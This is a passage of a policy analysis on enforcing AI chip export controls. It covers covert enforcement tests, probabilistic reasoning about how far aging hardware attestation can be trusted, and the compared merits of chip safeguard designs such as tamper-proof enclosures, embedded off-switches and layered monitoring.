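There is no public sign that anyone has planted violations to test the enforcement of AI chip export controls. The nearest examples do not test enforcement in this way. In early 2026, BIS made independent security testing in the United States a condition of some chip licences for China, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains, but this does not test whether officials notice a violation. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announces seizures of more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from an investigation of alleged real smuggling. An agency could be running covert tests that it has not disclosed. GAO kept its own covert tests secret until they were over.

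A first programme could use four tests. The time limits below are suggestions.

| What the overseer arranges | What enforcement should do | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| A chip moves from its declared site to another permitted site | Ask the owner why its location has changed | No question within two weeks |
| A server stops reporting | Demand an explanation after a week and visit after a month | Either step fails to happen |
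| An inventory contains one wrong serial number | Compare it with sales records and query it | The reviewer accepts the inventory |
| A chip moves, but valid reports keep arriving from its old site | Discover the move through a visit or other records | The next scheduled visit passes the site |

The fourth test imitates a secret break, so it measures whether the other layers would catch what attestation missed. The vendor would have to alter the results for the named chips inside its own verification service. It should not make spare signing keys for the test, because someone could steal them.

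For each test, the overseer should record how far the warning got. A location check may flag the chip correctly, but an analyst may then ignore the alert or a manager may override it, as allegedly happened to the compliance holds at Supermicro. Counting that test as a success because the technology worked would hide the failure of enforcement.

The tests differ in cost, so the programme need not aim for the same confidence in each. Suppose it costs $2,000 to disconnect a server and $50,000 to move a chip and its paperwork. Running 299 tests would then cost about $600,000 for disconnections and about $15 million for moves. Thirty moves would cost $1.5 million and could show only that the miss rate was below 9.5%, which might be enough if other checks also looked for moved chips.

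BIS could also use GAO's method and have a fictitious buyer apply for chips. That would test the vetting before a sale, which location reports cannot do.

### Who knows about the tests

Whoever authorises a test should not be accountable for its result. For BIS, the Commerce Department's inspector general could authorise tests, or GAO could do so on behalf of Congress. A lawyer should approve each plan, because moving a chip could break export rules. Keeping the chips where their owner may lawfully hold them would avoid most of this risk.

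The written approval should list every chip involved. Otherwise, a cooperating owner who lost 50 chips could later claim that all 50 were part of a test that involved only five.

BIS's analysts, their supervisors and the vendor's monitoring staff must not know that a violation is planted. The inspector general's experience at airports supports keeping this from supervisors, since supervisors at San Francisco received the warnings. The owner has to know, and in the fourth test so does an engineer at the vendor, but both should handle BIS's questions as they normally would. A duty officer with the full list of planted violations should be reachable at all times, so that nobody arrests an innocent employee or blacklists a cooperating company.

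Airport auditors notify airport police and TSA's local security directors before a test, partly for the testers' safety. GAO didn't tell NRC about its tests until they had ended. Chip tests don't involve carrying a fake bomb past armed guards, so they are closer to GAO's, and BIS's leadership could also stay uninformed. Anyone who learns of a test by accident should have to report it within a day, and the overseer should then exclude any catches in the affected tests from the score.

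### Publishing the results

Too much secrecy can stop an agency from repairing a fault. In August 2025 the Homeland Security inspector general sent the Secretary an urgent letter about a finding from new checkpoint tests, according to Capitol Releases. The department then let only 13 people see a key finding, none of them in TSA's leadership, CBS News reports. The inspector general's report questioned whether the equipment could cope with a recent change in screening rules. Nearly five months after the final report, TSA had not formally replied, although replies are due within 90 days. CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* suggests that the rule change was still in force in September 2026.

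There are good reasons for some secrecy. Roth accepted that the 2015 details should stay classified, and a Homeland Security spokesperson complained that the numbers in such reports never look good. A high published miss rate might also encourage smugglers. But the 67-of-70 figure leaked anyway, and the public had no other results to compare it with.

For chips, the overseer could tell BIS and the vendor everything immediately, and give the score within a month to Congress and the allied governments that rely on the reports. For each broad kind of violation, it could then publish the number of tests, the number missed and the confidence limit once BIS had fixed the fault or after 90 days, whichever came first. The method used in each test could stay secret for longer. The deadline should be fixed because an agency with a bad score could otherwise keep asking for more time.

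### Tests between treaty partners

Planted violations are riskier under a treaty. If one state's inspectors find 40 undeclared chips in the other's territory, the host could say that they were a test. The two states could prevent this with sealed advance commitments:

1. Before a test, the host writes down which chips it will use, where, when and for what kind of violation. It adds a long random number.
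2. It puts the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same fingerprint.
3. It gives the fingerprint to its partner's treaty office, which records the date and tells the inspectors nothing.
4. If the inspectors raise an alarm, the partner asks in private for an explanation. The host has 48 hours to reveal the text and the random number, and the partner checks that they produce the recorded fingerprint.

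The random number keeps the partner from guessing the description. Without it, 200 possible sites, 365 days and three kinds of violation would give only 219,000 simple descriptions, and a computer could try them all almost instantly.

A cheating host could still abuse the system by sealing a commitment for every real violation and opening only the ones that inspectors noticed. The treaty therefore has to limit the number and size of the tests and require the host to open every commitment by a fixed date and produce the chips. With ten tests a year, 50 chips in each and 90 days before opening, the host could gain about 125 chip-years annually, far less than it would gain by diverting thousands of chips.

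The host also learns which violations its partner fails to notice. A joint office could reduce this advantage by choosing the kind of test and the site by lot, so that the host could not target the weakness it most wanted to test. But the host would still see when no inspectors came, and only the host would know about the gap until the commitment was opened. For tests that inspectors should notice within days, the states could agree to open the commitments after two weeks instead of 90 days.

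## How much to trust attestation, and for how long

Covert tests are infrequent, but the official receives thousands of clean attestation reports every day. She has to decide how much they should reassure her and when to stop relying on them.

### A million clean reports

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio. Here, that is the chance of a clean report if the safeguard is secretly broken, divided by the chance of one if it is sound. The sum is easiest with odds, meaning the chance of a break divided by the chance of no break:

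new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Someone with a stolen key can sign as well as the chip can, so a valid attestation is about as likely after a break as without one. If an official starts with a 5% chance of a break, her odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Each valid attestation multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, a million valid attestations leave the odds at 0.053.

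A forged report's chance of passing is close to 1, but small differences can add up over many reports. If every forged report had an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, a million clean reports would divide the odds of forgery by about 22,000. But the failures probably aren't independent, because a forger with the right key and procedure will pass every time, and one who has made a mistake will probably notice it in his own trials. Suppose that one forger in ten would eventually produce a report that fails. Even an endless run of clean reports would then multiply the odds of forgery by only 0.9, lowering its probability from 5% to about 4.5%.

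The reports are still useful for monitoring owners who can't forge them. They just can't show whether any owner can.

### Too good to be true

A long run of agreeing evidence can be a bad sign. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, consider a police line-up in which witnesses normally pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In the 1% of line-ups that are biased, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether he is guilty or not. If the chance of guilt starts at 50%, it peaks at about 94% after three witnesses have all picked the suspect, then falls because further agreement makes bias more likely. According to the paper, ancient Jewish courts had to acquit a defendant whom the judges condemned unanimously.

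Chips that never miss a report should raise a similar suspicion. In an earlier example, 200 of 10,000 servers stopped reporting in a month for innocent reasons. At that rate, a buyer with 500 servers would have about ten stop reporting each month, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 24,000 if servers fail independently. A perfect record might mean that a program is sending the reports in the servers' place. But a realistic record is only weak evidence that the reports are real, because a careful forger would let a few servers stop reporting.

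Repeating a test also stops helping once a fault in the test is the most likely source of error. Gunn and colleagues give the example of checking that a large number is prime, which some encryption requires. Each round catches a non-prime at least three times in four, so 64 rounds should leave an error chance of no more than 1 in 2^128. But on a computer without error-correcting memory, a stray fault can change the program so that it accepts every number. After the program has been in memory for a month, the chance of this is about 2.6 in 10 trillion. About 21 rounds reduce the ordinary error to that level, and further rounds hardly help. The chance of a fault also grows the longer the program stays in memory.

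Attestation has the same problem on a larger scale. A vendor can truthfully say that the chance of forging a signature without the key is negligible, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million.

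Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. An official might be 99.9% sure that the mathematics of the signature is sound, 96% sure that only the chip can use its key, and 99% sure that the software does what its designers intended. Multiplying these gives about a 95% chance that all three hold, which leaves about a 5% chance of a break. Most of that 5% comes from the possibility that something other than the chip can use the key, which a stronger signature scheme would not reduce.

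### How doubt grows

The chance of a break rises after the sale, because owners have time to study the chip and people who know its secrets change jobs. The simplest model assumes that new breaks arise at a constant yearly rate λ. If the chance of a break is q₀ at the start, then after t years it is

q = 1 − (1 − q₀) × e^(−λt).

With q₀ = 5% and λ = 10% a year, the chance after three years is 1 − 0.95 × e^(−0.3), or about 30%.

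Evidence from outside the safeguard can lower it again. Suppose inspectors then make two independent checks, each with a 50% chance of exposing a break that someone is exploiting. Both would miss it a quarter of the time. If both find nothing, the chance of a break is

0.296 × 0.25 / (0.296 × 0.25 + 0.704),

or about 10%. The answer depends heavily on the yearly rate.

| Yearly rate of new breaks | Chance of a break after 1 year | After 3 years | After 3 years and two clean checks | Time until the chance reaches 10% without checks |
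|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 11% | 3% | 32 months |
| 5% | 10% | 18% | 5% | 13 months |
| 10% | 14% | 30% | 10% | 6 months |
| 20% | 22% | 48% | 19% | 3 months |
| 30% | 30% | 61% | 28% | 2 months |

The last column uses the 10% reliance threshold from the earlier example.

The model assumes that nobody repairs a break, that a sound safeguard always passes a check, and that the yearly rate never changes. It also assumes that someone is exploiting the break where the inspectors look. If half of all breaks were in use only at other sites, two clean checks would lower the 30% to about 21%, not 10%. If both inspectors used the same method, so that both caught the break or both missed it, the result would be about 17%.

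More frequent checks keep the chance of a break lower. If breaks occur at a rate of 10% a year, one such check every six months keeps that chance between about 5% and 10%, as long as the checks stay clean and independent. With one check a year, it settles between about 10% and 19%.

### Where a yearly rate could come from

Published flaws are the most obvious record. When Intel fixes a security flaw in its protected processors, it may publish a new minimum level that machines must reach to count as up to date. Intel calls this a recovery event. Event 18 began on Intel's systems on 12 November 2024 and event 20 on 12 August 2025, which is two more events in nine months, or nearly three a year.

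If each recovery event had meant a broken export safeguard, few chips would have kept a working one for a year. But many flaws would not let an owner forge a report, and Intel was publishing fixes. On the other hand, the record omits flaws that smugglers keep secret and physical attacks that Intel does not try to stop. The rate of recovery events could therefore be far higher or lower than the rate at which export safeguards would break.

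An official could instead count only the published attacks that would have let an owner forge a report. If she found two in ten years for comparable chips, the estimated rate would be 20% a year, but with so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 72%. She should also keep her own copy of the record, because Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* warns that its table may leave out processors that Intel no longer services.

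Secret flaws are harder to study, but in 2017 the research organisation RAND published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, an analysis of 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The exploits came from a private group that RAND treated as a stand-in for a state. The report gives the flaws an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed only 5.7% of the flaws the group was keeping secret.

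According to Defense Daily, RAND counted a flaw's life from its first private discovery to its public disclosure. The 6.9-year figure therefore measures how long breaks stay hidden, not how often new ones arise. It can still help readers judge how much reassurance to take from a lack of disclosures. If chip breaks came to light at that pace, three years without a disclosure would lower the 30% estimate only to about 25%.

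The figure also depends on which flaws researchers count. In another RAND dataset, flaws in IT infrastructure lasted about three years on average, longer than flaws in other kinds of software. With that average lifetime, three quiet years would lower the estimate to about 20%.

Neither dataset's results can be applied directly to chips. Ablon warns that her results apply only to similar datasets, and hers consists largely of flaws in products such as Windows and Linux. Many people study those products, but few outsiders can afford to buy AI servers and take them apart. A chip's owner has physical access to the hardware and may have millions of dollars to gain. Studying a chip also can't reveal that its key was stolen, because the chip may have no flaw.

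The official also can't assume that a serious break would be discovered sooner than a minor one. RAND found no pattern to which flaws lasted longest, and severe flaws were not fixed faster than minor ones, according to The Intercept (2017). Ablon thinks limited data probably explains the lack of significant differences, so a pattern may still exist.

### Fresh reports and old keys

The age of a report is easy to measure. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), describe three ways to do it:

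- The chip can add a signed timestamp, but many protected environments have no clock of their own and cannot trust one outside.
- The checker can send a nonce. This dates the signature, but the measurements inside may be older.
- A central service can send every chip the same identifier for the current period. This saves the checker from keeping track of a separate nonce for each chip, but an attacker who delays the identifiers could make an old report seem current.

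Whoever checks the attestation report compares its age with a limit set in their own policy. RFC 9334 acknowledges that the chip's condition may change just after it signs the report, so a limit can only shorten the time in which a change could go unnoticed.

Trust in a key should be dated from the last time someone independent confirmed that the safeguard worked, not from the latest report. If a chip signed a report five seconds ago with a key that has been in the buyer's building for four years, the report is recent, but nobody outside the buyer's company has had a chance in those four years to notice whether the key was stolen. Asking for reports every minute instead of every day would not help.

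A new key would help if someone had stolen a copy of the old one from the maker's records. But it wouldn't restore trust if the chip's circuits let the owner read any key inside, because he could read the new one too. Intel notes that some trusted parts of its processors, such as the CPU logic, cannot be updated.

RFC 9334 says that a checker may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and refuse to trust the same model in someone else's hands. An export official could apply this by assuming a lower yearly rate of new breaks for chips in an independently guarded data centre than for chips in the buyer's own building.

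After someone discovers a break, the official would need to reopen every decision that relied on reports signed since the last independent check, so each approval should record the date of that check.

### What status levels leave out

In RFC 9334, the verifier's policy determines whether the evidence is acceptable, and the relying party's policy determines what to do with the result. The result can be a simple yes or no, or a detailed set of findings. By default, the relying party does not believe that a device is compliant. The relying party may write a policy in which the same result permits less as time passes, but the standard does not include one.

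Intel's checking software for its processors comes closer to giving a graded result. It reports a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate", the date of the security level the machine has reached, and the relevant security advisories. Intel says that a status other than "UpToDate" is fairly common after a recovery event, because cloud companies need time to update all their machines. Rejecting every such machine immediately would mostly penalize honest owners.

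By default, Intel's service allows a 12-month grace period before it applies a recovery event, according to a post on Intel's support forum. An official using the default could see "UpToDate" for a machine that lacks a fix published 11 months earlier. She can avoid this by requesting the "early" data, which apply the latest event immediately.

Intel also tells platform owners how to get a longer grace period by downloading the old checking data the day before the new data come out, then using the old data until they expire. This is convenient for a company updating its own machines, but an export official should download the data herself instead of accepting a copy from the buyer.

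Status data can also be wrong. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a post by forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, explains that Intel's data for a time required a more extensive update than some machines needed. Separately, Intel's checking software omitted some security advisories from its list, though the status was correct. A policy that rejected machines only for particular advisories could have accepted machines to which the omitted ones applied.

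Intel's trust in a processor also has an end date. Customers may be able to pay for more servicing after the regular period. Once all servicing ends, Intel stops looking for flaws in the processor, and after the next recovery event the processor can no longer get a positive result from the newest data. This is a good precedent for chip safeguards, because nobody has to prove that the old processor is broken. Until then, however, the processor's status reflects only the flaws Intel knows about.

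### Ways to write down the doubt

A single probability is the simplest record, and it can be compared directly with the reliance threshold. But a figure such as "10%" does not show whether it comes from years of testing or a hurried guess.

A range of yearly break rates shows more of the uncertainty than a single rate. If the rate is between 5% and 20%, the chance of a break after three years is between 18% and 48%. That whole range is above a 10% threshold, so the official can refuse to rely on the safeguard without settling the exact rate. After two clean checks, the chance of a break is between 5% and 19%. That range includes the threshold, so another check would be worthwhile.

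Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, records ignorance as a separate quantity. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, plus a base rate to use where evidence is missing. Suppose an official assigns 0.7 to the safeguard being sound, 0.1 to its being broken and 0.2 to uncertainty, with a base rate of 0.5. Her overall probability that it is sound is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. Another official who assigns 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02, with the same base rate, also gets 0.8, but new evidence should move him much less.

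The method can represent ageing by moving belief into uncertainty. If belief moves at 10% a year, the first official's belief falls to about 0.52 after three years, her uncertainty rises to 0.38, and her overall probability drops to 71%. Representing age this way is more honest than claiming new evidence of a break, but few legislators would know how to use a result expressed as three numbers and a base rate.

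A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can list "defeaters", which are specific reasons the argument might be wrong. For attestation, these might include a key copied at the factory or an undisclosed physical attack. Each defeater should have an owner and a review date. Unlike a bare figure such as 5%, the list shows an auditor what to investigate, but it gives no rule for when to stop shipments. An official would do best to use a range for that decision and a safety case to explain the reasons behind it.

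### A worked schedule

*Attestation Results* (2023), an IETF draft that builds on RFC 9334, quotes a US executive order's statement that trust in digital infrastructure "should be proportional to how trustworthy and transparent that infrastructure is". For exported chips, this could mean fixed levels of permission. The schedule below starts at 5% and uses a yearly rate of 10%.

| Level | Chance of a break | Reached without checks | What the official may do |
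|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | At the start | Accept clean reports in place of routine visits |
| 2 | 10–20% | After 6 months | Let reports decide where inspectors go first, but visit every buyer once a year |
| 3 | 20–40% | After 20 months | Release only small batches, and inspect each one before the next |
| 4 | Over 40% | After 4 years and 7 months | Approve nothing that depends on the reports |

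The lines come from the reliance threshold. The harm from a mistake is nine times the benefit if reports replace visits, which gives a threshold of 10%. The harm is perhaps four times the benefit if some visits continue (a 20% threshold) and one and a half times if batches are small (40%).

Some events should change the estimate between those dates:

- If an independent inspection finds nothing, the official halves the odds of a break.
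- If researchers publish an attack on a closely related chip, she triples them. This means she thinks such news is three times as likely if the buyer's chips are also breakable.
- If the maker stops looking for flaws in the chip, the yearly rate doubles.
- If the buyer misses the deadline for a security fix, it drops one level until it installs the fix.
- If someone demonstrates a forgery, or intruders reach the maker's signing keys, the chips go straight to level 4.

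Here is how the schedule might work for one buyer.

| Date | Event | Chance of a break | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The first chips arrive | 5% | 1 |
| 1 July 2027 | An inspection finds nothing | Falls from 9.6% to 5.1% | 1 |
| 1 January 2028 | The next inspection is due, but nobody is available | 9.7% | 1, then 2 from mid-January |
| 1 April 2028 | Researchers publish an attack on a related chip | Rises from 11.9% to 28.9% | 3 |
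| 1 July 2028 | Two inspections by different methods find nothing | Falls from 30.6% to 9.9% | 1, then 2 within three days |
| 1 October 2028 | Another inspection finds nothing | Falls from 12.2% to 6.5% | 1 |

In July 2028 the estimate is just low enough for level 1, but it would rise above 10% again within three days. To avoid such reversals, the schedule could require an estimate below 8% before a buyer returns to level 1.

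The buyer lost level 1 in January because the agency had no inspector available. The official knew less about the chips than the schedule required, so the loss was justified, though it may seem unfair. The buyer could offer to pay for an inspection, as long as the agency chose the inspector.

The official also needs ways to resolve doubts. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings under a treaty by first requesting clarification, then investigating the suspicious site, and then using more intrusive methods than the treaty would normally allow. In extreme cases, the inspecting state could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, because a state might otherwise build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

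The schedule should limit how much the official may trust attestation, but it should not require her to trust it that much. If she has a good reason to distrust a buyer at level 1, she should be free to send an inspector anyway.

### Are these numbers just guesses?

Nobody has measured a yearly rate of secret breaks in AI chips, and the factor of three for a published attack is a judgement. But the official still has to decide whether to approve the next shipment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about risk in general, noting that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities from experts.

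An agency that relies on attestation without estimating how often new breaks arise is still assuming a rate. Suppose it relies on attestation for three years without any outside check, and would stop if it thought the chance of a break was above 10%. If it put that chance at 5% at the start, its policy makes sense only if new breaks arise at less than about 1.8% a year. The agency should have to say whether it believes the rate is that low, and the chip's maker could be asked to defend the figure in public.

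A stronger complaint is that putting a number on a guess can make people trust it too much. An agency under pressure to approve sales could choose a rate of 2% instead of 10% and keep buyers at level 1 for more than two and a half years. It should therefore set the rates before it knows which sales depend on them, and publish its reasons and the range. People outside the agency should choose at least some of the experts.

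The agency can also test some of the guesses. Covert tests can put bounds on how often inspections catch a break, which the schedule assumes is half the time. Each year, experts could forecast how many attacks researchers will publish on particular chips, since forecasts of secret breaks can't be scored. If an expert gave a 5% chance a year for each of ten chips and researchers then published four attacks in two years, that expert should have less say in the next estimate.

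## Chip designs that expect some safeguards to fail

An official can prepare for a secret break by trusting attestation less as it ages. Chip designers can also add parts that keep working when another part fails, or that reveal the failure. Four proposals from 2025 try to do this, but most of their hardware has not been built, so their security claims are predictions.

### A sealed enclosure with its own processor

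*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass between them. It signs claims about the chip, such as its location or how much computing it has done, without revealing the owner's secrets. It can also enforce rules, for example by blocking a chip that has missed a firmware update.

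The vendor keeps the AI chip's design secret, but the guarantee processor would be open source, so engineers from every country in a treaty could study its design. They would still need to check that the devices in the racks match the published design.

If somebody tampers with the enclosure, sensors wipe the chip's private key. The chip can then no longer sign reports, so the official can see that the safeguard has been broken. The owner could choose, or a treaty could require, a harsher response in which the enclosure permanently disables the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The sensors are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

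If the sensors fail undetected, however, valid reports may keep arriving. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers one enclosure easier to protect than many scattered parts, but calls the design a single point of failure. Inspectors could still discover the tampering if it left marks and they examined a large enough random sample of enclosures.

Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand even attacks by states, but admit that early versions may have to compromise on security. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They also estimated that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build the system into new chips and replace older chips at the frontier of AI. If a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the process would end between early 2029 and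 early 2033. Adding parts to existing servers would be faster but probably less secure.

### Thousands of off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small licence checks, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as an addition, and runs its own version of offline licensing. It requests licences from whoever authorises the chip's use, and each request includes a fresh random number so that old licences can't be reused. If its allowance runs out, the block stops and the chip's calculations go wrong.

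A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks a block may need more than that once designers add the protections that smart cards use.

Normally an attacker needs only one weakness, while the defender has to prevent them all. Petrie argues that the off-switches reverse this, because an attacker would have to defeat the blocks without damaging the operations they control. But 10,000 copies of one circuit would all share any mistake in it. Petrie therefore suggests using several designs with different cryptography, including some that use no cryptography.

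If four safeguard designs each have an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw, and every chip contains all four and stays locked as long as one works, the chance that all of them fail is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design from chip to chip. If each design were used in a quarter of the chips, one flaw would expose only that quarter, but the chance that at least one design is flawed would be about 19%, compared with 5% for a single design. On average, 5% of chips would be exposed, the same as if every chip used one design. Both approaches make a total failure much less likely, but only combining designs inside each chip reduces the average loss.

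Like other licensing schemes, off-switches give the official little sign that someone has defeated them. The authoriser might notice that a chip has stopped requesting licences, but a chip that had broken down or was in storage would also stop. Petrie suggests, as future work, that the blocks sign a log of the computations they allow, which investigators could check.

The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion to unlock 10,000 or more chips. That is up to $100,000 per chip, over three times the price of an H100, so the design has to withstand attackers who don't need to make a profit. Petrie also admits that a flawed block could stop an honest customer's chip.

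### Monitors and people outside the chip

Baker and colleagues add checks that do not depend on the AI chip's own security. Two of their six layers use devices attached to the chips:

- Network taps record a random sample of the data that chips exchange. Trusted computers check whether it fits the work the owner declared.
- Analog sensors measure things such as power use. Trusted computers compare the measurements with what the declared work should need, and rerun parts of that work to see whether the results match.

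If a broken attestation feature reported that 1,000 chips were idle while they were training a model, power meters would still show that the chips were busy. An inspector could then tell that the feature was broken without knowing how.

The three layers that depend on people can also protect the technical ones, because large-scale tampering would involve designers and technicians, who might reveal it. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model listed 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues expect such numbers to fall if AI takes over more of the work.

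The attached devices also have drawbacks. The most thorough network taps would require new networking hardware, and analog sensors leave a margin of error. Precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

### Audits and tamper responses

The workshop paper by O'Gara and colleagues is more of a research agenda than a single design. It distinguishes four kinds of protection:

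- Tamper-proof measures stop every relevant attacker.
- Tamper-resistant measures cost more to defeat than some attackers can afford.
- Tamper-evident measures let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply.
- Tamper-respondent measures react to an attack, for instance by deleting keys.

One proposed design combines evidence of tampering with a response to it. Every enclosure has tiny manufacturing differences, and the chip could derive its key from them each time it starts. Tampering would change the enclosure, so the chip could no longer produce the key that unlocks its secrets. This would work even if the tampering happened while the power was off, for example during shipping.

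The paper also recommends routine audits against standards modelled on FIPS and adapted to AI hardware. Much of the existing research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs an enclosure that lets the heat out. Engineers may need to do substantial work to adapt the old methods.

False alarms could also be expensive. If each chip had one false alarm per century on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 100 a year. Destroying a $30,000 chip each time would cost $3 million a year. Owners would press for less sensitive sensors, which would miss more real attacks. If the alarm only deleted a key, an inspector could examine the enclosure and let the maker install a new key.

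The four proposals differ most in who could learn of a failure.

| Proposal | If one part secretly fails | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed enclosure | Reports may stay valid if the tamper sensors are what failed | An inspector who examines the enclosure |
| Off-switches | Other blocks can still stop the chip | Perhaps the authoriser, but the planned log would help |
| Six layers | Other layers can still show a mismatch | Operators of the monitors, interviewers or intelligence agencies |
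| Audits and tamper responses | Other defences may still react | Auditors, or anyone expecting the chip's signature |

### The warning against early confidence

In their six-layer study, Baker and colleagues, including RAND researcher Lennart Heim, judge that security features in current and next-generation AI chips "appear unlikely to be robust". They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Academics told them that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

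Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government facing that cost might be tempted to keep trusting chips it knew were weak.

Ansari warns that policies which ignore attackers could "create a false sense of security" and delay better safeguards. Ansari's April 2026 review covers 20 mechanisms but does not build or test any. It rates both off-switches and the sealed enclosure as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. It rates physical inspection as something governments could use now.

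The designers concede much of this. Petrie and colleagues are confident only that some version of their proposal is feasible, and want work on it to begin soon. O'Gara and colleagues point out that delay is also a problem, because manufacturers keep making chips without the new safeguards. Even the six-layer study says that existing chip features might be secure enough.

The two sides therefore disagree more about when to rely on these safeguards than about whether to build them. A government could install early versions and collect their reports for a few years without relaxing any other check. This trial would reveal ordinary faults, but a patient attacker might wait until the government relied on the reports, so the government would also need to pay skilled outsiders to attack the system during the trial.

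### Six layers and one shared cause

Layers are most valuable when they fail independently. If each of six layers misses 30% of violations, the chance that all six miss one is

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07%.

If there is also a 5% chance that one cause defeats all six, the chance of a miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0007 ≈ 5.1%.

An official who assumed independence would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of about 70.

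| Number of layers | Fully independent | With a 5% chance of a shared failure | With a 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

If the layers have a 5% chance of failing together, going from four layers to six barely helps. Three layers with a 1% chance of failing together miss less than six with a 5% chance. Money for a seventh layer might therefore be better spent on separating the existing ones.

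Using different kinds of layer also helps. If the 5% cause defeats the three technical layers but not the three that depend on people, the overall miss rate is about 0.2% instead of 5.1%. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and the mix of technical and human layers is a good reason to take that claim seriously. But both kinds of attached device could send their data to the same trusted computers, so a fault in those computers could defeat two layers.

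| Shared cause | What could fail together | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | Attestation, location checks and licensing that use its keys and firmware | A monitor from another maker, with an open design |
| One key authority | Every licence or report that depends on its key | Several parties who must sign together, and different keys for different batches |
| One factory | Every chip in a production run | Taking apart a random sample and comparing it with the design |
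| One data source | Every check that uses the same list of chips | A second list, such as server makers' delivery records |
| One inspectorate | Site visits, interviews and examinations of seals | A second inspectorate, and covert tests of both |

The code library behind the ROCA flaw was a shared cause of this kind. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because it could affect a whole production run. As with identical fakes, checking more chips would hardly help an inspector who could not recognise the alteration. O'Gara and colleagues note that the growing complexity of chips makes alterations harder to recognise.

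Layers can also fail together without sharing a part, because some violations are hard for all of them to detect. When few people know about a violation, for example, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence all become less useful. Suppose each layer misses 10% of easy violations and 50% of hard ones, and half of all violations are hard. Each layer then misses 30% of violations on average, but about 0.8% get past all six layers, roughly ten times as many as if the layers failed independently. Overseers should therefore run covert tests against all the layers at once, as well as one layer at a time.

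### Evidence or prevention

Tamper resistance makes breaks rarer, while tamper evidence makes them easier to discover. We can compare them using the earlier example, in which relying on a sound safeguard gains 1 and relying on a secretly broken one loses 9. With a 10% chance of a break, the expected result is 0.

| Change to the design | Chance of a break | Breaks discovered in time | Expected result |
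|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | None | 0 |
| More resistance | 5% | None | +0.5 |
| More evidence | 10% | 80% | +0.72 |

On these figures, if inspectors discover more than about 56% of breaks in time, evidence helps more than halving the chance of a break.

Tamper evidence also reduces false assurance more than tamper resistance does, because officials can learn from it that their confidence was wrong. Tamper resistance makes such mistakes rarer, but the remaining ones stay hidden. It might even make them more harmful, if a reputation for strength persuades a government to cut its inspectors.

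Ansari recommends tamper-evident assurance like the IAEA's as the standard for states. Petrie and Aarne likewise think evidence of tampering is enough for verifying past use, since it deters attackers who fear discovery. For promises about future use, they also want tampering to disable the chip, because an attacker who doesn't mind getting caught could otherwise break the safeguard openly and keep using the chip.

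Marks on an enclosure are useful only if an inspector sees them. A treaty partner might let inspectors choose which enclosures to examine in its data centres, but a smuggler will not let them examine stolen chips. Off-switches on exported chips could therefore prevent harm that evidence alone would not. The official should still require chips with off-switches to send regular signed reports. Otherwise, a chip that nobody can inspect could run for years after someone defeats its switches.
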